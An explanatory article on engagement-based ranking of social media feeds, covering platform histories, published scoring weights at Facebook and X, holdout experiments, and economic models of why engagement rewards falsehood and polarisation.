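# How engagement-based ranking mixes truth with popularity in social media feeds, and what the people who built it understood

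## What is an engagement-ranked feed?

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform shows a user, in an order the platform chooses. Most large platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and Reddit, use engagement-based ranking, which orders items mainly by predictions of how likely that user is to click on them, comment on them, share them or keep watching them. Before engagement-based ranking spread, many feeds showed the newest posts first.

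Ranking feeds by engagement is controversial because a post can hold people's attention without being true. Critics blame ranked feeds for spreading false claims and turning political groups against each other. The companies answer that there is far too much material to show unsorted, and that people use their products less without the ranking. Some of the engineers and researchers who worked on these systems have agreed with the critics on particular points, and academics have since tested some of the claims.

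### The basic terms

A Facebook feed might hold a cousin's holiday photos, a question from a gardening group the user joined, a video by a stranger and an advert for shoes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes this mixture as "connected content" from friends, groups and pages, "recommended content" from accounts the user may have no tie to, and ads.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) defines engagement as an action a user takes on an item, and counts time spent looking or watching along with clicks, likes and comments. The paper came out of a daylong workshop with academics and people from seven platforms, so its definitions are probably close to the industry's own. Someone who lingers over a friend's photos and writes "looks lovely" underneath has engaged with them. Engagement doesn't imply approval,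 so a furious reply to a neighbour's post about parking also counts, as does a downvote.

Engagement-based ranking orders the feed mainly by the predicted probability that this user will engage with each item. The woman at breakfast nearly always comments on her cousin's photos and mostly scrolls past the gardening group, so the photos go above the gardening question even when the question is newer. No large platform ranks by predicted engagement alone. The platform combines several predictions into a score for each post, then adjusts it. Tom Cunningham, an industry insider, writes in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that there are hundreds of these adjustments. Some depend on whether the post is a photo or a video, others on whether it looks like spam.

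A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Facebook still has one, with ads mixed in, on a separate tab called Feeds. Even when platforms give a test group a "chronological" feed, they typically keep some filters for bad content and some rules to keep the feed varied, as Cunningham and colleagues point out.

Retention means whether users keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by counting daily or monthly active users. Someone who opens Instagram every morning counts as a daily active user even if she never likes a post. Retention therefore differs from engagement, which is what a person does with a particular post. The two often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse, but clickbait can get a click and also make the reader less likely to come back.

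The last term is the quality score, a rating of an item that does not depend on who views it. For example, a post that promises a prize to everyone who shares it gets the same spam score in every user's feed. Platforms get these scores from paid raters, from software trained on the raters' labels, or from fixed rules. Most of the scores are designed to detect nudity, abuse, spam, copied material or websites with a doubtful reputation, rather than falsehood. Meta lists a fact-checker's verdict of "false" among its signals, but a post has no verdict until someone checks it. A sincere, well-written post that is wrong about a medicine could pass most of the other tests.

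### Why platforms rank at all

In 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking Facebook's feed, told reporters that the median user had about 1,500 potential stories waiting each day. Facebook put roughly 300 of them in the feed and left out the other four in five, as Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* recounts. Instagram's *See Posts you Care About First in your Feed* (2016) reported that people missed 70 percent of their feeds on average, at a time when Instagram still showed posts newest first. Both companies had an interest in making the number of posts look large, but anyone who follows a few hundred accounts will find the general picture believable.

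Popularity is an old way of choosing what goes on top. Cunningham compares ranked feeds to lists of bestsellers, highest-grossing films and top-charting songs, and argues that offering people a random selection of everything available would waste their limited attention. The comparison is partly fair. But a bestseller list is the same for every reader and is labeled as a ranking by sales, so readers don't mistake it for a list of the most accurate books. A feed is different for each user, and its heading, if it has one, is something like "Home", which doesn't show how posts are ranked.

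A newest-first feed is also ranked, and it favours whoever posts most often. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, made this point in September 2026 while Australia was consulting on a law to let users turn ranking off. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, quotes him saying that a chronological feed "ends up getting overwhelmed with content from companies, brands, and publishers". He also warned that engagement can fall by as much as 50 percent without ranking. Constantin grants the complaint about brands but replies that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and that they would not stop the day ranking went away. She also observes that the Australian legislators behind the law regard time and engagement on the platform as the harm, so the fall Mosseri warned of is the result they wanted.

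### When the platforms switched

Facebook moved to a ranked feed first, but in stages. Its News Feed began in 2006 as an algorithmic selection of friends' most interesting activity, according to Adweek's *Facebook's Latest News Feed Redesign*, then gradually became a real-time stream, which was made the default view in March 2009. In October 2009 Facebook made a ranked view the default again, favouring popular or engaging posts. Some users protested because they wanted updates in chronological order, according to a HuffPost timeline of the feed.

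Two years later Facebook put everything in a single stream with the most interesting stories at the top. *Interesting News, Any Time You Visit* (Tonkelowitz, 2011) announced the change on the company's blog and promised that the feed would act like "your own personal newspaper". Software did most of the editing. At about the same time Facebook replaced its original ranking formula, EdgeRank, with a more complex system based on machine learning, which finds patterns in past behaviour instead of following hand-written rules. MarTech's *EdgeRank Is Dead* reported this in 2013, about two and a half years after the new system was introduced.

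Twitter and Instagram introduced ranked feeds in 2016. Facebook already had one, and in June of that year it published a blog post explaining how it worked. Fortune (2016) covered the post and quoted Mosseri, who ran News Feed before he ran Instagram, on the need to be "more and more proactive" in telling people how the feed worked.

Twitter had announced its own change in February. When a user came back after some time away, the posts she was "most likely to care about" would appear at the top, and the rest would follow, newest first as before. People had to turn the feature on at first, but Twitter said it would turn it on for everyone in the coming weeks and leave an off switch in the settings. It also reported that people who used the feature tended to tweet and retweet more, but people who go into their settings to try something new may be keener users to begin with.

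Instagram announced on 15 March 2016 that it would order each user's feed by how likely she was to be interested in a post, her relationship with the person who posted it, and how recent it was. The new feed had reached all users by 7 June (Owen, 2016). Instagram assured users that "all the posts will still be there, just in a different order". But by the company's own figure, the average user missed 70 percent of the posts in her feed, so changing the order changed which posts she saw.

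Reddit followed in 2021. Its home feed already used a sort called Best, which ranked posts using upvotes, downvotes, the age of the post and how long someone had spent in a community. The new version used machine learning to personalise the list for each user of the mobile app, according to the company's announcement in Social Media Today. This made the feed rely less on other people's votes and more on predictions about the reader.

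X, formerly Twitter, still ranks its feed by engagement. It published the code of its current system in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the system combines posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers and ranks them all by predicted probability of engagement, instead of relying on features that engineers designed by hand. Australia's Parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds. *My Feed, My Way* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), which announced the draft in September, said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default. These requirements could matter a good deal, because few people look for such settings. Most of the platforms at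 the 2024 paper's workshop said that fewer than 10% of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts.

### Two posts about a vaccine

Suppose a feed contains two posts about a new vaccine for teenagers. The top post, by a stranger, claims that the vaccine damages the heart, and the one below it, by a local doctor, claims that it does not.

The post may be at the top because it is right and people shared it to warn their friends, because it is false and alarming and many people argued in the comments, or because it is both right and alarming. In all of these cases, the platform could record much the same large numbers of comments and shares, and its predictions based on those records would be much the same. The same problem would arise if the doctor's post were at the top, since a reassuring post can climb because it is accurate or because it makes fun of anxious parents.

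The order also depends on who is looking. Meta's list of signals includes how often a user interacts with each friend's posts and how they have responded to similar posts before. If a woman's brother follows the doctor's clinic, he might see the same two posts in the opposite order from her. The order each of them sees would partly reflect their own habits, not a judgment on the vaccine.

How much a post's position should count as evidence depends on how much more likely a true post on this subject is to reach the top than a false one. If the chances are equal, finding a claim at the top shouldn't change the reader's opinion. If a true post is twice as likely to get there, finding the claim there should double the odds she gives to its being true, and if a false post is twice as likely, it should halve them. But she can't tell which case she is in. The answer may differ between recipes and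 vaccines, and it may change when the platform adjusts its ranking. Cunningham names vaccines, partisan politics and race relations among the subjects that misinformation very often concerns.

### Exposure, belief and polarisation

People who argue about feeds often treat three separate questions as one: whether ranking shows users more false claims, whether users believe what they see, and whether the feed divides them.

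An audit is a study that measures from outside what a ranking system shows. It can try to measure exposure by counting the false posts about the vaccine that appeared in people's feeds and estimating how many would have appeared without engagement ranking. This doesn't require asking anyone's opinion, but the estimate is difficult. Researchers usually use a chronological feed as the baseline, but the ranked feed normally uses quality scores too, and the chronological feed may have filters. The comparison shows how two actual products differ, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement.

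Counting the posts people see doesn't measure what they believe. One parent may scroll past the claim about heart damage ten times and dismiss it each time, while another sees it once and cancels the appointment. To measure belief, researchers have to ask people what they think. Preferably, they first assign people to different feeds at random, so that any difference in the answers comes from the feed and not from the sort of person who chose it.

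Polarisation is also distinct from falsehood. The most common measure in this field is affective polarisation, which means dislike of the opposing political party's supporters. An accurate report that one party's voters vaccinate their children less often could increase it by making the other party's voters think worse of them. Many falsehoods also have no political effect. A fake cure for baldness, for example, can fool people of any party.

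There is some evidence that ranking affects exposure and attitudes differently. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking often shift what users say they have come across, such as bullying, but seldom move broad attitudes enough to show up in a typical experiment. They put the usual effect on outcomes such as well-being and polarisation below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The researchers also warn that this doesn't prove platforms have no effect on society. The experiments compare individual users, and many publishers say they respond to changes in ranking, so a ranking change could alter what publishers write and affect everyone in the experiment, whichever feed they had.

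## How is a post's score worked out, and why do platforms rank this way?

Each time someone opens a ranked feed, the platform's software gathers posts she might see, predicts what she would do with each one, and adds up the predictions to give each post a score. It then adjusts the order for quality and variety. Companies differ in the details, but Meta and X have both published descriptions that follow this outline.

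### Gathering the candidates

Engineers call the posts that could appear in a feed "candidates". Facebook starts with all new posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, except those Meta has flagged for breaking its rules. Meta adds recommended posts from strangers after it has ranked the rest.

X ranks posts by friends and strangers together, so it first has to narrow the whole platform down to a manageable number of posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the company's 2025 code gathers about 1,700 candidates each time a user opens the feed. To find posts by strangers, the current software turns the user's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's, according to the notes to the code X released in May (X, 2026). Filters then remove duplicates, old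 posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

A post that fails at this stage can't appear, however well it would have scored. The local doctor's reassurance about the vaccine might never reach a user who has only liked posts about vaccine injuries.

### Predicting what the user will do

For each remaining candidate post, the software estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions. X's May release lists fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, following, blocking and reporting. Facebook has more than 100 prediction models, and some of them predict how other people will respond. One estimates how many further comments a post will get if the user comments on it or shares it, so a post can rank higher in her feed partly because of the comments it is expected to get when it appears in her friends' feeds.

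Neither company lists a prediction of whether the post is true. The closest prediction on Meta's list is how likely the user is to find a news article informative. That is a prediction about her opinion, and Meta doesn't list it among the predictions it uses most. X's model also scores each post independently of the other candidates. If the stranger's claim about heart damage and the doctor's answer to it are both candidates, the answer doesn't affect the claim's score.

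The best predictors are mostly past engagement rates. Cunningham points to how often this user has engaged with similar posts and how often other people have engaged with this post. More complicated models help most when a post or user is new and has little history. Meta's list of signals includes the share of a post's viewers who clicked, liked or commented.

Early likes bring a post more viewers, and those viewers bring more likes. Suppose 10% of people would like each of two posts if everyone saw them, but by luck the first gets eight likes from its first 50 viewers and the second gets two. The first post now has a like rate of 16% and the second has 4%, so the platform shows the first to many more people. Its rate will drift back towards 10% as they see it, but the second post may never get enough viewers for its rate to recover.

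X seems to make some allowance for smaller accounts. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who read the code in December 2026, reports that the system tests some new posts from accounts with under 50,000 followers by placing them around sixteenth in strangers' feeds. Luck still matters, because X chooses posts for the trial by their early likes and ends it after two hours or 200 views.

### Adding the predictions up

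The platform then combines the predictions:

score = sum of (ranking weight × predicted probability)

A ranking weight is the number by which the platform multiplies the predicted probability of an action. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts, while the weights are the company's judgement of how much each action is worth.

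Facebook's best-known point values date from 2018, when it adopted a measure of success called meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to internal documents cited in Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

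Here is how those points would treat two posts, leaving out the multipliers. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Points | Sober report: probability | Sober report: points added | Provocative falsehood: probability | Provocative falsehood: points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Plain reshare | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
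| **Score** | | | **0.30** | | **1.09** |

The falsehood scores more than three times as high as the sober report, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. More than 80% of its score comes from comments, and that score would be the same if every commenter said the post was wrong. With equal weights for all three actions, the sober report would have scored slightly higher, at 0.115 to 0.10. The example shows how much the weights matter, but it isn't evidence that real falsehoods draw more comments than real reports.

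The example also simplifies by treating the points as ranking weights. Facebook used the points to measure its success and tuned its ranking to raise the total. The weights in the ranking formula could have been different numbers, but a ranking tuned to raise this total will tend to favour posts that people comment on.

It makes sense to give comments more points than likes, because people like far more posts than they comment on, and with equal weights the likes would drown out the comments. Cunningham and colleagues also report that people from the platforms commonly believe actions which take effort, such as a long comment or a repost with text, are better signs that a user will come back. But a long comment counts as the same sign whether it expresses thanks or outrage.

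Because the formula is a sum, a post can make up for having few of one action by having many of another. Li and Gao call this "engagement fungibility". A fixed number of likes adds as much to the score as one reply. Changing the weights changes that number, but a post that gets no replies can still rise on likes and reposts alone.

### Adjusting the order

Platforms then adjust the results. If an author already has a post near the top, X lowers the scores of their further posts, and Facebook tries not to show several posts in a row from the same group or page. X's 2025 code also multiplied a post's score by 0.75 if the user didn't follow the account it came from, although Bekavac and Mayer note that this was a default the company could override on the live site.

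Platforms also score posts for quality. Meta ranks a post lower if it predicts that the post is "problematic". X removes spam and gore in a final check of the posts it has chosen. These corrections can lower a popular falsehood's rank, but only if a classifier or fact-checker has identified it.

### Watch time at YouTube

On YouTube, a click reveals very little about whether the viewer enjoyed the video. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, published in 2016 by YouTube engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes the design of the site's recommender. Cunningham cites it as a description of an architecture that many platforms use. One network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred candidates, and another ranks those candidates, mainly by the watch time expected each time a video is shown in the list.

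For example, suppose 10% of people would click on a video with a shocking thumbnail and watch it for one minute on average, while 4% would click on a plainer video and watch it for eight. The shocking one has an expected watch time of 6 seconds per impression and the plainer one about 19, so the plainer one ranks higher. Ranking by clicks would reverse the order. The engineers said they used watch time because it captures engagement better, while ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish. YouTube had already moved away from clicks in 2012.

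Ranking by watch time works well against deception only when viewers notice it. A false documentary that fools viewers and keeps them watching for forty minutes would score very well. YouTube has since added predictions of how users would answer a survey about the video, as Cunningham and colleagues describe, but a viewer who has been fooled might also rate the documentary highly.

TikTok's formula looks much like the others. In 2021 The New York Times published a formula from an internal TikTok document. The formula added up predictions of likes, comments and playing time, each multiplied by a value.

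### What X has released since 2023

X has published more of its ranker than any other large platform, in several instalments starting in March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. In that first release, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. The formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* welcomed this because it lets people improve their feeds by telling the system what they don't want. Twitter updated the weights file soon after the release.

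In 2025 X brought its language model, Grok, into moderation, labelling and ranking. In January 2026 it published the code for a system built around a model of the same type. X left the weights out of that release "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. Outsiders could see that the system added up predictions, but without the weights they couldn't work out which posts it would favour.

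X published the weights in August 2026, in a release that made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could even run the ranker themselves. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, lists the main weights: 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like.

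The weights apply to predicted probabilities rather than to counts of likes or copied links. Copying a link has forty times the weight of a like, but hardly anyone copies links, so it can still add less to a post's score. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the link adds 0.02.

Cutting the reply weight from 13.5 to 5 narrowed the gap between the sober report and the provocative falsehood, but the falsehood still scores higher. If we count only likes, reposts and replies, the report scores about 0.13 and the falsehood 0.46 under the 2023 weights, and 0.085 and 0.20 under the August 2026 weights. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranker, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election, and found that the new weights left the order almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.995. Their simulation predicts likes, retweets,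 replies and quotes, so it probably can't show the effect of the 20 points for a copied link.

Negative weights might matter more. Mick gives the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August and −55.72 by early December, and the weight on a report as −234. At the August figure, a 1 in 200 chance that the user will choose "not interested" subtracts 0.216, more than the falsehood's whole score. This strongly limits posts that annoy the user but only weakly limits falsehoods that please her, since she has no reason to press the button.

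X also appears to be acting against posts that fish for replies. Mick found "reply bait" labels in the December code, along with X's description of a rule that predicted replies to a post with that label don't count towards its score. One switch is missing from the public code, so he couldn't confirm that the rule is live. He also found a rule, switched off, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it got more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. X calls this rule "negativity", so somebody there presumably thinks that a lot of reposting is a bad sign.

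Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's 2025 code depends on a model, a list or a setting that the company hadn't released. They also found 36 references to settings left over from 2023 that the running system no longer uses, which a casual reader could mistake for live ones. They examined code from before the 2026 releases, and the August release filled at least one important gap by including the weights. Even so, outsiders can't confirm that a company runs the code it publishes.

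### What the other platforms publish

Meta describes its predictions in words but gives no weights. Under the 2018 MSI points, any emoji reaction, including an angry one, counted five times as much as a like. Meta now uses predictions of an angry reaction to rank a post lower.

Meta's ranker may soon look more like X's. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that the company is merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A language model can consider what a post is about, whereas older systems relied mostly on who had clicked on it. In principle, that could help a platform recognise a dubious medical claim. But according to X's notes, its ranking model predicts the same sort of actions as before, and the score is still a weighted sum of those predictions.

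### Why platforms rank by engagement

Platforms rank by predicted engagement mainly because it makes people use the product more. The best evidence comes from holdouts, random groups of users whom a company keeps on an older or simpler version of the system for comparison.

Twitter kept a small group on a chronological feed from 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than people with the ranked feed. In experiments that Meta ran with academics in 2020, switching users to a chronological feed cut their time spent by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Cunningham puts the usual gain from ranking at 1% to 9% in daily active users and at least 10% in time spent. A company with two billion users would notice losing even 1% of them, which is 20 million people.

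In an earlier Facebook test, which ran for only ten days in 2018, time spent fell by 3% and was still falling when the test ended, while engagement, measured in MSI, fell by about 20%. Engagement can therefore drop much faster than time spent. This may help explain why Mosseri warned that engagement on Instagram could fall by up to 50%, when the 2020 experiment found only a 10% fall in time spent there. However, Instagram has also changed a good deal since 2020.

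These experiments compare whole products, including their filters and quality scores, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. They also measured only the people whose feeds changed. Cunningham thinks the full effect is larger because users affect one another. If a woman's friends open the app less often, she gets fewer replies and has less reason to open it herself. I think habits formed under the old feed also affect how people use a new one, but they don't seem to explain the whole effect, because the Twitter group's shortfall was measured years after the switch.

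### What "optimising for engagement" can mean

Executives often deny that their company optimises for engagement, and critics insist that it does. Both can be right, because "optimises for engagement" can refer to the company's goals, the tests it uses to decide which changes to launch, or the formula that ranks posts.

Companies usually aim for retention and revenue. Cunningham argues that leaders would give up a lot of engagement for more daily active users. Facebook's move to MSI partly supports this, since the company accepted less of one kind of engagement to get more of another, along with more retention. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and according to Hagey and Horwitz the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected the change to reduce time spent, and it did. But tests in August 2018 showed that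 it had slowed the fall in comments and had mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

Platforms use launch tests to decide whether to release a particular change to everyone. These tests typically run for one or two weeks and count things like clicks and posts seen, because those change quickly. Such short-term results can be misleading. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality scores, leaving out some that included the ones against clickbait. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. If the company had relied on a short test, it might have dropped the quality scores and lost users. Teams therefore also compare their work with a holdout group over six to twelve months, but many still have short-term engagement targets.

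The critics' case is strongest on the ranking formula, which mostly adds up predicted engagement. Even a company that cares only about retention needs something it can measure to put in the formula, and nobody can observe how much one holiday photo contributed to a user's return next month. In theory, the company could choose the weights that keep the most users over the long run. But Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to find those weights, because experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, and ordinary usage data mixes the effect of posts with differences between the people who saw them. So companies rank by clicks, comments and time spent, which they can measure within seconds, and occasionally check whether people are still coming back.

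## Why do engagement and truth come apart?

A platform can record a like within a second of showing a post, but finding out whether a vaccine damages the heart takes large trials and years of medical records. This difference in speed causes much of the trouble with ranking by engagement. The rest comes from how publishers respond to clicks, which users do most of the liking and sharing, and how few of the available posts reach the top of a feed.

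### Reacting before checking

Cunningham argues that engagement measures how good a post seems when someone sees it. For a joke, that is nearly all there is to measure, because nothing the reader learns later will change whether it made her laugh. But readers usually can't tell whether a factual claim is true, so ranking by engagement favours claims that are sensational or intriguing, whether or not they are true. Cunningham compares this to selling apples only by how they look, which would leave shoppers with apples that look delicious but taste bland.

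People on Facebook often share links without opening them. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. About 75% of the forwarded links came from people who had not clicked on them first. Politically extreme links and links that matched the user's own politics attracted more of these shares. Some sharers may have read the article elsewhere, such as on the newspaper's own site, so the proportion who shared without reading is probably somewhat lower.

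People who do read a post often read it quickly, and this seems to help false news more than true news. In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent three news items a day to 110 students' phones for two weeks, soon after the news came out. Some items were genuine or paraphrased, and in others a language model had inserted a falsehood. Some items, chosen at random, disappeared after seven seconds. The students rated how likely each item was to be accurate, from 1 to 5. The time limit raised the ratings of false items by 0.22 points and made no clear difference to the ratings of true ones. The gap between the ratings of true and false items shrank from about 1.1 points to 0.8, so even when hurried, students could usually tell that something was wrong.

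When there was no time limit, the item stayed on the screen during the questions, but hurried students had to rely on memory, so the experiment didn't test speed alone. Nearly all the students were young women at one German university. On the other hand, being asked about accuracy three times a day probably made them more careful than usual.

Haste explains why engagement is a poor test of truth, but not why falsehoods would do better than true claims. If people liked true and false posts equally often, the top of the feed would contain the same proportion of falsehoods as the rest. Falsehoods need some extra appeal to be over-represented there.

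False posts can have extra appeal partly because their writers are free to choose what to say. Cunningham and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which each additional word that was both moral and emotional made a tweet 12% more likely to be shared, and a study in which people shared posts about their political opponents about twice as often as posts about their own side. Someone who makes things up can write angry posts every day, because they don't have to wait, as an honest writer does, for something to happen that deserves anger.

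Another common explanation is that falsehoods are more novel and therefore more surprising, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports two controlled experiments in which people more often shared information that agreed with their beliefs, even though it surprised them least. Changing the information's novelty made no difference to sharing. Confirming what people already suspect may do more to spread a false story than surprising them does.

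### Honest and dishonest publishers

Cunningham has a simple model of how publishers could create a negative relationship between engagement and truth. Every publisher can produce a fixed number of headlines, which differ in how clickable they are and whether they are true. Honest publishers choose the most clickable true headlines, while dishonest publishers choose the most clickable headlines whether or not they are true.

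For example, suppose a publisher has thought of ten headlines about a vaccine, of which four are true, and can run only one. Each headline's appeal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, whether or not it is true. An honest publisher runs the most appealing of the four true headlines, which will have an appeal of 80 on average. A dishonest publisher runs the most appealing of all ten, which will have an appeal of 91 on average and a 60% chance of being false. The most appealing published headlines are therefore false more often than the others, even though the false headlines publishers thought of were no more appealing on average than the true ones.

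Readers would presumably learn to distrust exciting headlines. Cunningham allows for this in a more formal version of the model, where each reader sees one headline and its appeal, s, but not who wrote it. Clicking is worth s to her if the publisher is honest and nothing if it is dishonest. The more she expects to gain, the more likely she is to click. The appeal of honest publishers' headlines follows a fixed distribution, while dishonest publishers can choose any level of appeal.

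If readers believed everything, the dishonest publishers would all write headlines with the greatest possible appeal. Readers would then find that the most exciting headlines were usually worthless and would click on them less, so some dishonest publishers would move to slightly duller ones. This continues until every level of appeal that dishonest publishers use earns the same number of clicks. For that to happen, a click must have the same expected value at each of those levels. Call this value κ (the Greek letter kappa):

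share of headlines that are true × s = κ

so, for any appeal above κ,

share of headlines that are true = κ / s

When s is below κ, all the headlines are true, because even a headline that everyone trusted would earn a dishonest publisher fewer clicks than a more exciting one. At s = 2κ half the headlines are false, and at s = 4κ three quarters are.

The value of κ depends on how many dishonest headlines there are. If honest headlines are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and there is one dishonest headline for every four honest ones, κ works out at 50:

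| Appeal (s) | Share true | Expected value of a click |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 25 |
| 50 | 100% | 50 |
| 75 | 67% | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 |

In this example, a fifth of all headlines are false, but half of the most appealing ones are. With equal numbers of honest and dishonest headlines, κ would fall to about 27, and 73% of the most appealing headlines would be false.

False headlines survive in this model even though readers are already as sceptical as they have reason to be. If readers stopped clicking on exciting headlines, dishonest publishers would stop writing them. The exciting headlines that remained would all be true and worth reading, so readers would start clicking again and the dishonest publishers would come back. Being more sceptical wouldn't help an individual reader either, because she can't tell which exciting headlines are false. If she ignored every headline with an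 appeal of 100, she would miss the true half along with the false half.

Scepticism softens the effect, though. In the model, every headline above κ gets the same click rate, so a platform that ranked by clicks couldn't tell a headline with an appeal of 60 from one with an appeal of 100. It would put all the headlines above 50 at the top in no particular order, and a third of those are false, compared with a fifth overall. Real readers are probably less sceptical than this. To learn how much to doubt, they would have to find out afterwards which headlines were false, and most people who read that a vaccine damages the heart never find out whether it does. If readers doubt too little, the most exciting headlines still get the most clicks, and more than a third of the headlines at the top of the feed are false.

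The model also leaves out reputation. Cunningham notes that newspapers don't print whichever headline would sell the most copies that day, because that would hurt their sales in the long run. A newspaper can lose a subscriber it has misled, but people reading a feed full of strangers find it harder to remember who misled them and easier to blame the whole feed.

Scepticism plays a more useful role in the model in *Social Networks and the Market for News* (Kranton and McAdams, 2020), which assumes that true news costs money to produce and that readers want to pass on only true stories. When producers earn money from views, news is less truthful in networks where people have many connections, because even false stories spread widely there. But if outsiders add false stories, readers can become more careful about what they share, which can lead producers to make more true news. Cunningham's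 honest publishers can't respond this way because their supply of headlines is fixed. Whether scepticism helps therefore depends partly on whether honest publishers gain enough from careful readers to cover the cost of reporting.

### When the keenest sharers hold extreme views

Accurate posts can rank below less accurate ones even when nobody lies. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) describes a platform where news items are spread evenly on both sides of the truth and most are close to it. The problem comes from the people who like and share them.

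In their model, each person starts with an opinion about an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and each news item contains an estimate of it. Both the opinions and the estimates follow bell curves centred on its true value. Before clicking, people can see only whether an item is on their side of the debate, and most of them prefer items that are. They are also more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

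After clicking, a person sees the actual estimate and may like or share the item, but only if it is within half a standard deviation of her own opinion. People with extreme opinions are more likely to be the sort who like and share at all. In the simplest version of the model's formula, the chance of being such a person is

1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is how far her opinion is from the middle, in standard deviations. The chance is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation away, and 86% for someone two away.

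The platform ranks items by popularity. Each click adds 1 point to an item's popularity, and each like or share adds η points. The next person sees the updated order, so early likes help an item get more clicks and likes later.

Germano and his co-authors show that the clicks on items at any position y are roughly proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × supply of items at y

where h(y) is the average number of likes and shares per click that an item at y would get without ranking. If η is zero, clicks simply follow the supply, which is greatest near the truth. But h is lowest there among the common opinions. Using the simplest formula, h comes to about 0.015 for an item exactly at the truth and 0.09 for one that is 1.25 standard deviations away on either side. With η at 10, the less accurate item gets about 1.6 times as many clicks as the accurate one, and with η at 100 it gets about four times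 as many. The wildest items gain little, because hardly anyone holds an opinion close enough to like them.

In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the items people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, measured as the difference between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. The paper's term for this is "crowding-out the truth". The accurate items are still available, but further down the list.

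Engagement also rises with η. Everyone in the model clicks on exactly one item, so all of the increase comes from likes and shares. A platform that cared only about engagement would make η as large as possible, while someone who cared only about reducing misinformation and polarisation would set it close to zero. Germano and colleagues propose a tax on likes and shares to bring these two choices closer together. They also use surveys to check for the predicted polarisation after Facebook's 2018 switch to MSI.

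They then let the platform personalise the ranking by giving less weight to clicks and likes from the other side. This raises engagement and polarisation but hardly changes the average distance from the truth. Each side reads more of its own inaccurate items and fewer of the other side's.

The result depends heavily on who likes and shares. The model assumes that people with extreme views do so more often, and there is some evidence for this in politics. Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of national news and politics were concentrated at the two political extremes, while shares of sport, entertainment and travel were not. When they changed the model to make everyone equally likely to like and share, raising η had the opposite effect. The average distance from the truth fell from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, because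 most people's opinions were close to the truth and their likes moved accurate items up the ranking. The same ranking formula could therefore promote less accurate political news but more accurate restaurant tips.

The result also depends on the truth lying in the middle of the debate, which makes people with strong opinions wrong by definition. An appendix places the truth far from the line that divides the two sides. Many people close to the truth are then also keen to share, and a higher η leads people to more accurate items. Vaccines could be a case like this. If nearly all the evidence is on one side and most people lean that way, some of the keenest sharers will be doctors.

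According to the paper, its results are not a mechanical consequence of its assumptions, because the ranking keeps feeding back on itself. That is fair for the size of the effect, but the direction depends on whether the people who share most are more wrong than everyone else, which has to be checked topic by topic.

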